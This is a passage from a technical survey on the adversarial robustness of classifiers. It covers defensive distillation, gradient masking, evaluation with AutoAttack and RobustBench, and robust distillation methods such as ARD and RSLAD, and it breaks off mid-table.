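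Large logits can arise without a high temperature. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) points out that large weights are enough to produce them, for instance when training does not penalise their size. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. Projected gradient descent was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. Rescaling also restored the gradients of a later defence, GAIRAT, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021).

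Researchers still propose logit scaling as a defence in a more limited setting. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a new random number each time someone queries the model, to mislead attackers who see only its output scores. The predicted label never changes, so the defence would not affect attacks that use only labels, such as the Boundary Attack.

### The extended version of 2017

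Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade defensive distillation and proposed a new version. It keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and passes on the teacher's uncertainty about each training image instead of its class probabilities.

1. Train the first network on hard labels with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units.
2. Run every training image through this network N times with dropout still active, and record the logits each time.
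3. Calculate the uncertainty σ(x), which is the average squared distance of these logits from their mean.
4. Add an extra "outlier" class, and give it a probability of α·σ(x)/σₘₐₓ in the image's new label, where σₘₐₓ is the highest uncertainty of any training image. The correct class gets the rest.
5. Train the second network on these labels.

With α = 0.9, an image with a third of the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 70% for the correct class and 30% for the outlier class. The network should then learn to treat unfamiliar inputs as outliers. To help against very small perturbations, Papernot and McDaniel also added a training loss term that depends on the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect logit.

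Papernot and McDaniel tested the method only on MNIST, with 20 dropout runs per image. The defended network classified 97.28% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% as outliers. The fast gradient method, the saliency-map attack and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. Papernot and McDaniel counted the defence as successful if the network gave the correct label or chose the outlier class. By that measure, the defence succeeded on a large share of the examples from the first two attacks when the L2 change was below 4. Changes above about 5 began to alter the digit itself.

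Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. This is a serious weakness in the defense because an attacker can choose κ freely.

To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel also made adversarial examples on separate networks of the same design, some defended and some not, and tested them on the new version of the defence. These transferred examples had results similar to those of direct attacks, whereas the original defence had failed against transfer. This is good evidence that the new version relied less on hidden gradients. However, Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and results on MNIST alone do not show that the method would work on photographs.

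### A test on text classifiers

Soft labels and temperatures can apply to any classifier, so the defence might have worked better on data other than images. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) tested it on news articles in four categories and on positive and negative film reviews. The student networks learned mostly from soft labels, with a 10% weight on the hard labels.

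The attack ranks the words of a text by the size of their gradients and works through them in that order. It deletes adverbs and replaces or adds other words, using synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one category. In one example, inserting the word "Yukos" into a report on an Olympic basketball match changed the network's answer from "Sports" to "World".

| Training | News: accuracy | News: attack success | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: attack success |
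|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 75.9% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 98.4% |
| T = 10 | 73.3% | 97.6% | 79.8% | 96.1% |
| T = 20 | 72.8% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 96.6% |
| T = 30 | 73.9% | 97.2% | 79.5% | 97.4% |
| T = 40 | 74.4% | 97.8% | 78.0% | 96.6% |

Distillation reduced the attack's success by at most 2.3 points and lowered accuracy on the reviews by 6 to 10.5 points. The attack needed slightly more changes to fool distilled networks. For news articles, the average rose from 3.5 words to between 3.9 and 4.5, while the median stayed at 2. Adversarial news articles made for one undistilled network fooled distilled networks 32% to 34% of the time and other undistilled networks 37% of the time.

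Soll and colleagues suggested that gradient masking had little effect because the attack uses gradients only to decide which words to try first. A poor ranking only delays the attack, which can move on to the next word until the label changes.

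## How robustness is tested

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. In the first tests of defensive distillation, the attack was weak. Researchers therefore need to know how strongly a failed attack supports the claim that a network is robust.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack can give only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then fools it on 400 of those. That leaves 500 correct, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%.

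A lower bound requires certificates, each a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's label for a given image. If 300 of the 1,000 images have certificates, robust accuracy is at least 30%, and the true value lies between 30% and 50%.

One way to obtain a certificate is to follow ranges of values through the network. Take an invented network with a single input x, in which the correct class leads its rival by

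s = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1).

At x = 0.5, the lead is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4. With a budget of 0.1, the first unit stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, so the lead is at least 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.2 and no attack can succeed. With a budget of 0.3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.2, which is too low to rule out an attack. But the lead stays at 0.4 over that whole range, because the two units rise and fall together. The calculation bounds each unit separately, so it can fail to certify an input that has no adversarial example within the budget.

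The lower bound from proofs and the upper bound from attacks can be close when a network is trained to have provable robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Attacks reduce the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leading CIFAR-10 networks score more than twice as high under attack, but those scores are only upper bounds on their true robust accuracy.

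### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking, which leaves an attack without useful gradients, can make an upper bound on robustness far too high, as in distilled networks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe other defences that mask gradients by design, for example with a step that has no gradient, random choices that change between runs, or so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

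Athalye and his co-authors list five signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has and more.
- Success stays below 100% when the budget has no limit. An attacker could then replace the whole image with one from another class.
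- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. The suggested test tries 100,000 or more points within the budget.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it permits every change that the smaller one did.

These signs may miss some cases, and well-behaved gradients don't prove that a network is robust. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of projected gradient descent attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradients from step to step. The number of steps before the attack caused the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better.

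### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye's group examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers argued they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table gives accuracy under the group's attacks. The figures for the first seven defences exclude any adversarial training that the designers had added. The perturbation budgets differ between rows, but most are 0.031 (about 8/255) in the L∞ norm.

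| Defence | Data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detection from distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Transforming or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Randomly switching off units | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry's group) | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
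| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. One attack ran the network normally to get its output, but calculated the gradient as if each sudden step in the code were a slope. This reduced accuracy from 50% to 0%.

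The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy further, to 67%, which is the second sign on the list. The new attack lowered it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

Testing defences that use randomness required a different method. The designers of one such defence, which randomly resizes and pads images, had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead optimised the attack's average result over random draws, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

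Some of these defences were based on theories about the cause of adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding was designed to break the linearity that Goodfellow's group had blamed. Its failure is weak evidence against that theory, since the layers after the encoding could still behave almost linearly. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are meant to move an altered image back to the manifold of natural images before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold that Defense-GAN itself defines, which even a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the defence finds the nearest point on the manifold only roughly, which interfered with the attack and limited its success to 45%.

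### Attacks designed for the defence

All seven defences had passed their designers' own tests. Athalye's group concluded that every new defence should be tested against an adaptive attack, which is built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker has to respect only the stated limits, such as the maximum size of the perturbation and the norm used to measure it. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack. Slowing the search for an adversarial example from one second to ten does not make a network more robust.

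The group also recommended choosing the best attack separately for each image. Suppose one attack fools a network on only the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on only the last 50. Each attack alone leaves the network with 50% accuracy, but using whichever attack works on each image reduces accuracy to 0%.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill, and their strength varies with the person who designs them, which makes defences hard to compare. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test with no settings to tune. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks:

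1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary with each of those nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the helpful ones. It uses the network's output scores but no gradients, and stops after 5,000 queries.

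Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget, and a run of 100 steps checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if progress has stopped, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

Using four attacks guards against any one of them failing. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of a network from Mądry's group and two other defences.

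| Attack | Adversarial training | Pang and colleagues' defence | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, logits ratio | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four | 44.04% | 0.00% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks agree closely, and Square Attack is weaker, as expected of an attack that doesn't use gradients. On the second network, the cross-entropy attack barely works, although adversarial examples exist for every image. On the third network, Square Attack is the strongest, which is also a sign of gradient masking. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points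 for 13 of them.

### A loss that logit scaling cannot evade

The difference of logits ratio fixes the weakness that large logits exploit. For an image with correct class y, it is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack tries to increase this value, which lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive when it is wrong.

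If the logits are 6, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives the same value, −(600 − 400)/(600 − 100) = −0.4. The table compares the ratio with the cross-entropy loss, calculated with 32-bit numbers.

| Quantity | Logits 6, 4, 1 | Logits 600, 400, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct class | 0.876 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy gradient for each logit | −0.124, 0.118, 0.006 | 0, 0, 0 |
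| Correct logit minus largest other logit | 2 | 200 |
| Difference of logits ratio | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With the larger logits, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as it does in a distilled network. Scaling the logits does not change the ratio at any image, so the ratio's gradient with respect to the pixels does not change either. An attack that uses this gradient therefore takes the same steps on both networks. This holds even if a defence scales the logits by a different factor for each image.

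The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero. The basic loss therefore needs at least three classes. For a similar reason, the targeted version in AutoAttack replaces the third-largest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

In Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD with this loss was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

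### Where AutoAttack falls short

A fixed test can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks to keep new defences from becoming tailored to AutoAttack. The leaderboard now shows the lowest known accuracy next to the AutoAttack score.

The difference matters most for defences that add a component to an already robust network. MeanSparse adds an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's activations, and another defence adds a block based on differential equations (a neural ODE). The table combines RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all at a perturbation size of 8/255.

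| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the addition seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced the new network's robustness to slightly below the original's. The attacks on MeanSparse used the method that broke thermometer encoding. The attack on the neural ODE defence used adversarial examples transferred from the original network.

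### Current records

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the best CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score that is not on the leaderboard. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a Swin-L network with MeanSparse as the top RobustBench entry, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a much higher figure.

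| Data and L∞ budget | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Vision transformer ViT-g/14 (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

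All four networks are robust because of adversarial training, and three of them used far more images than the standard training sets contain. Bartoldson's group added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Wang's group trained on ImageNet and about a billion web images. To save computation, they trained first on 5.12 billion samples at only 84 pixels per side, then on far fewer at 224 and 336.

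Wu and colleagues measured how much the extra images contribute. They trained a smaller vision transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Under 40 steps of projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 56.9% with CIFAR-10 images alone, 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic, and 73.6% when all of them were. This fits the argument by Schmidt's group that robust learning needs more data, although the synthetic images also reflect what the generator has learned about the classes.

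Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. These are rough estimates because the ordinary networks' accuracies came from published sources, with different training methods, and many of the CIFAR-10 designs had no exact match.

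### Images that no longer fit their labels

More data and larger networks may not take robust accuracy to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network took just over 10²¹, so this extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion.

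In a small study by Bartoldson's group, people scored about 90% on the attacked images. In roughly one case in ten, an L∞ change of 8/255 had altered a 32 × 32 picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Such an image is not an adversarial example, but the standard test still counts the network's answer as a mistake. Perhaps 10 of the 25 percentage points between the best network and a perfect score are therefore due to the test. The group called for attacks that produce only images that still match their labels.

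Testing with a single budget in a single norm also measures only part of a model's robustness. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. *Auto-ART* (2026) first screens models for gradient masking, partly by comparing white-box and black-box results, then attacks them in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes). It assumes that a model may fail worst in a norm it wasn't trained for.

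Even a network that resists every small change may classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 images that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements per image. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

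The low scores partly result from the design. When two classifiers disagree and a person must choose between their answers, exactly one classifier matches the person, so the pair's average has to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the rest, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

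## Distilling from ordinary and from robust teachers

Defensive distillation made a network's adversarial examples harder to find by inflating its logits, but did not remove them. Its failure left open whether soft labels help when logits stay at their normal size, and whether a student can gain robustness from a robust teacher.

### Ordinary teachers under strong attack

Hinton's form of distillation does not inflate the logits, because the teacher first trains at temperature 1. If two of the teacher's logits differ by 5, distilling at temperature 30 shrinks the gap to 0.17. The student's logits are also divided by 30, so it matches the teacher by learning logits that differ by 5. The student therefore has ordinary gradients when it runs at temperature 1.

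Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tested CIFAR-10 students trained on soft labels from an ordinary teacher. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at an L∞ budget of 8/255. All CIFAR results below use the same budget unless stated otherwise. The teacher, a ResNet-18, had 94.75% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. A ResNet-18 student scored 94.92% and 0%, and a student using MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, scored 93.53% and 0%. The soft labels therefore gave neither student measurable robustness.

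Label smoothing, which Papernot's group had used as a comparison, needs no teacher. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the correct class gets probability 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) recommended it as a defence because it brings the gradients of the logits closer together, so that, by a linear estimate, an attack needs a larger perturbation. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Fu, Chen and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9 and compared it with an adversarially trained one.

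| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| Projected gradient descent, transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The apparent robustness comes from masked gradients. The transferred attack does far more damage than the standard white-box attack, which is one of the warning signs Athalye's group listed.

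Smoothing shrinks the logits, the opposite of what defensive distillation does. At α = 0.9 with ten classes, the label gives 19% to the correct class and 9% to each of the others. A network fits this label best when the correct class's logit leads the others by log(19/9) = 0.75. Fu's group found logits between about −0.08 and 0.7, compared with −5 and 15 after training on hard labels. The distance to the decision boundary depends on the ratio of the lead to the gradient, so the smaller lead offsets much of the benefit of smaller gradients. Fu's group also found that larger steps, restarts and distant starting points helped attacks escape misleading directions, but did not find out why smoothing makes the gradients misleading.

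Moderate label smoothing can still help when combined with adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites earlier work in which moderate smoothing improved robustness and heavy smoothing reduced it. The paper also shows how a robustness test can mislead. Combining label smoothing with one-step adversarial training masked the gradients, which made the model appear more robust than it was.

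### Inherited adversarial examples

A student distilled from an ordinary teacher has adversarial examples, but not necessarily the same ones as its teacher. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked a ResNet-50 teacher on 5,000 ImageNet test images and kept the roughly 85% of altered images that fooled it. These images fooled an independently trained ResNet-18 in 44.2% of cases and ResNet-18 students of that teacher in 48% to 52%, depending on whether the student had learned to match the teacher's soft labels, an intermediate layer or its final features.

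In another pair of networks, Ojha's group made the adversarial examples on an unrelated network instead of the teacher. These fooled distilled and independent students about equally often, so distillation had not simply made the students easier to fool in general. The distilled students' greater vulnerability to the teacher's adversarial examples also disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network.

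Ojha and colleagues suggest that soft labels indicate roughly how far each image is from the teacher's decision boundary, so a student that matches these labels learns a similar boundary. The increase of four to eight points is small compared with the 44.2% that transfers without distillation. Most of the shared weakness must therefore come from something else the networks have in common, such as their training data.

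Some adversarial examples transfer to students much more reliably. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) looked for examples that would identify stolen copies of a model. The researchers trained 18 CIFAR-10 networks on a source model's predictions and 18 on the true labels, then searched for changes to images that fooled the first group but not the second. The selected examples behaved as follows on networks that the search had not used.

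| L∞ budget | Success on networks trained on the source's labels | Success on independent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% |

These figures are for examples chosen for this property. Examples that another method picked for being close to the source's decision boundary succeeded almost as often on independent networks (16.29%) as on copies (17.61%). Adversarially training the copy removed most of the inheritance, reducing success to 15% at a budget of 0.025.

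The more closely one network copies another, the more adversarial examples they share. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reconstructed networks almost exactly from their outputs, and every adversarial example made on a copy fooled the original. Training on soft labels copies a network less closely than some other methods do. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (2020) found that the teacher's adversarial examples fooled students trained to preserve the relations between images more often than they fooled students trained on soft labels.

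Attackers can use distillation to make adversarial examples that transfer better. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) trains a student to produce adversarial examples that provably transfer to its teacher, under certain assumptions. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) distils several teachers of different designs into one small student. The student's adversarial examples transferred to an unseen network at least as well as those from the group of teachers, and took much less computation to make.

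### Robust teachers and unaltered images

Students can also inherit useful behaviour that their training images do not demonstrate. Ojha's group trained a teacher on images with randomly altered colours. The teacher gave the same answer before and after a colour change 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without the teacher. A student that learned from the teacher's soft labels reached 82.1%, although its training images had no altered colours.

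Goldblum's group tested whether adversarial robustness passes on in the same way. They trained MobileNetV2 students on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with soft labels from robust teachers. One of the teachers used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with the loss

CE(f(x), y) + λ·KL(f(x′), f(x)).

CE is the cross-entropy loss and x′ is the attacked version of the image x, so the second term rewards answers that are stable under attack.

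| Teacher | Teacher under attack | Student, unaltered images | Student under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |

The first student kept most of its teacher's robustness without training on adversarial examples. The second lost nearly all of its teacher's robustness but was eight points more accurate on unaltered images than its teacher (84.41%). It had probably learned to match the teacher's labels by using non-robust features that the teacher ignores. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet teacher had 28.36% robust accuracy, and its student had only 1.30%.

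Giving hard labels just 1% of the weight in the loss cut the first student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and giving them 5% cut it to 9.65%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose to 91.58%. Temperature had a much smaller effect, with robust accuracy at 35.44% for a temperature of 1 and between 38% and 39% for temperatures of 10 to 100.

Soft labels specify the student's output at each training image, but not how quickly that output may change nearby. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two networks' gradients,

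λ·‖∇ₓCE(S(x), y) − ∇ₓCE(T(x), y)‖₂,

where S is the student and T the teacher. With this term, a MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.97% to 17.81%, and an ImageNet student's rose from 1.5% to 37.5%, without adversarial examples in the student's training. The low starting points may partly reflect the hard labels, which had as much weight as the soft ones.

Shao and colleagues also proved that a student that perfectly matches the teacher's outputs and gradients is at least as robust as the teacher if both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. This holds because two linear functions with the same value and slope at a point are equal everywhere. For real networks, they proved that the difference between the student's and teacher's losses under attack is at most the sum of four quantities: the student's departure from linearity, the teacher's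 departure from linearity, their losses on the unaltered image, and the budget times the difference between their gradients.

### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues then put adversarial examples into the student's training. Their method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), minimises

α·t²·KL(Sᵗ(x + δ), Tᵗ(x)) + (1 − α)·CE(Sᵗ(x), y),

where t is the temperature and δ is the change within the budget that maximises CE(S(x + δ), y).

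- The first term compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the unaltered one. The student has to reproduce the teacher's soft label throughout the region that the attack can reach.
- The factor t² compensates for the smaller gradients that come with a high temperature.
- The second term trains the student on the correct label of the unaltered image. Most of the experiments set α to 1, which removes it.
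- The attack follows the student's gradients and uses the correct label, so the teacher has no part in it.

Each teacher output depends only on an unaltered image, so a trainer can compute it in advance and reuse it.

The next table separates the effect of the labels from that of the adversarial examples. It gives MobileNetV2's accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Both teachers are ResNet-18 networks. The figure for unaltered images with hard labels comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), and the rest come from Goldblum's group.

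| Student's training images | Hard labels | Soft labels, ordinary teacher | Soft labels, robust teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 0% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial | 46.9% | 44.6% | 50.2% |

Training a student on adversarial examples with hard labels raises its accuracy from 0% to 46.9%. Replacing the hard labels with a robust teacher's soft labels adds another 3.3 points, while using an ordinary teacher's soft labels lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. If the robust teacher's labels are added first, they provide 38.2 points and the adversarial examples add 12. The two contributions overlap, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. The TRADES teacher passed on less robustness through unaltered images, and adding adversarial examples raised its student's accuracy from 21.7% to 50.4%. The robust teachers were also trained on adversarial examples, so even the 38.2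 points depend on them indirectly.

The gain persisted under other attacks. After 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, the student distilled from the TRADES teacher had 49.98% accuracy, compared with 46.51% for the same architecture trained adversarially on hard labels. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised robust accuracy from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%.

A student can also become more robust than its teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. The teacher was no larger than the student, so the softer targets or the second round of training must have helped.

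Training with ARD took 41 hours on one graphics processor, about as long as ordinary adversarial training, whereas distillation on unaltered images took 5. A faster version of ARD, which updates the attack and the weights together, also took about 5 hours and reached 37.07%. The same shortcut without a teacher reached 23.13%.

### Robust soft labels in every term

ARD still uses the correct label to generate its attacks. Zi's group replaced every hard label with the teacher's output. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), minimises

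(1 − α)·KL(S(x), T(x)) + α·KL(S(x′), T(x)),

where x′ is the image within the budget that maximises KL(S(x′), T(x)).

The first term trains the student to match the teacher on unaltered images, and the second trains it to give the same output under attack. The attack alters the image to maximize the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's soft label, even if the predicted class stays the same. The temperature is 1 throughout.

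Zi and colleagues tested two student designs against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The teacher, a WideResNet trained with TRADES, had a robust accuracy of 53.08%. The table shows each student's results from the point in training when it was most robust.

| Method | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, hard labels | 83.38% | 45.83% | 46.32% |
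| TRADES | 81.93% | 49.23% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 83.93% | 49.19% | 48.34% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 50.17% |

RSLAD improved on hard-label adversarial training by 5.7 points for ResNet-18 without losing accuracy on unaltered images. But TRADES, which has no separate teacher, achieved more than half of that gain. Zi's group describes TRADES as self-distillation because it uses the network's own output on the unaltered image as the soft label for the attacked one. By this comparison, a separate robust teacher adds only 2.3 points over TRADES for ResNet-18 and 3.0 for MobileNetV2.

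Part of the difference between ARD and RSLAD comes from longer training. When Zi's group trained ARD for 300 epochs, the same number they used for RSLAD, its score rose to 49.70%. Replacing only ARD's attack with RSLAD's gave 50.35%, replacing only the student's loss gave 49.94%, and replacing both gave RSLAD's score of 51.49%.

### Soft labels and robust overfitting

Continued adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images, which is called robust overfitting. This might happen because training forces the network to be certain about attacked images it cannot classify reliably. Softer labels would require less certainty. Zi's group tested three kinds of softer labels in the RSLAD procedure with a ResNet-18 student. The first row shows their results for ordinary adversarial training.

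| Labels | AutoAttack, best point | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 45.83% | 43.64% |
| Label smoothing | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary teacher | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust teacher | 51.49% | 51.32% |

The robust teacher's labels almost removed the late decline. Smoothed labels gave a higher peak than hard ones, but the network lost that advantage by the end, so soft labels alone don't prevent the decline. The last two rows use the same attack and loss, and their peaks differ by 8.6 points, which is the clearest measure of how much the teacher's robustness matters. The ordinary teacher's labels put most of their probability on the correct class, so they resemble hard labels. The small probabilities they give other classes may also reflect non-robust features, which would mislead a student learning to resist attacks.

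The same student and teacher design can produce opposite results depending on when in training the teacher is taken. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) used two versions of one adversarially trained network as teachers, one from its most robust epoch and one from the end of training. The earlier version reduced the student's robust overfitting, and the later version made it worse.

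### When a more robust teacher makes a worse student

Zi's group distilled six teachers of different sizes into ResNet-18 and found that the student's robustness rose and then fell as teacher size increased. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate.

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) found that size does not explain the pattern. They used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students with published CIFAR-10 teachers, which RobustBench labels by first author. In the table, overfitting is how far the student's accuracy under projected gradient descent falls from its best point to the end of training.

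| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Overfitting | Adversarial variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
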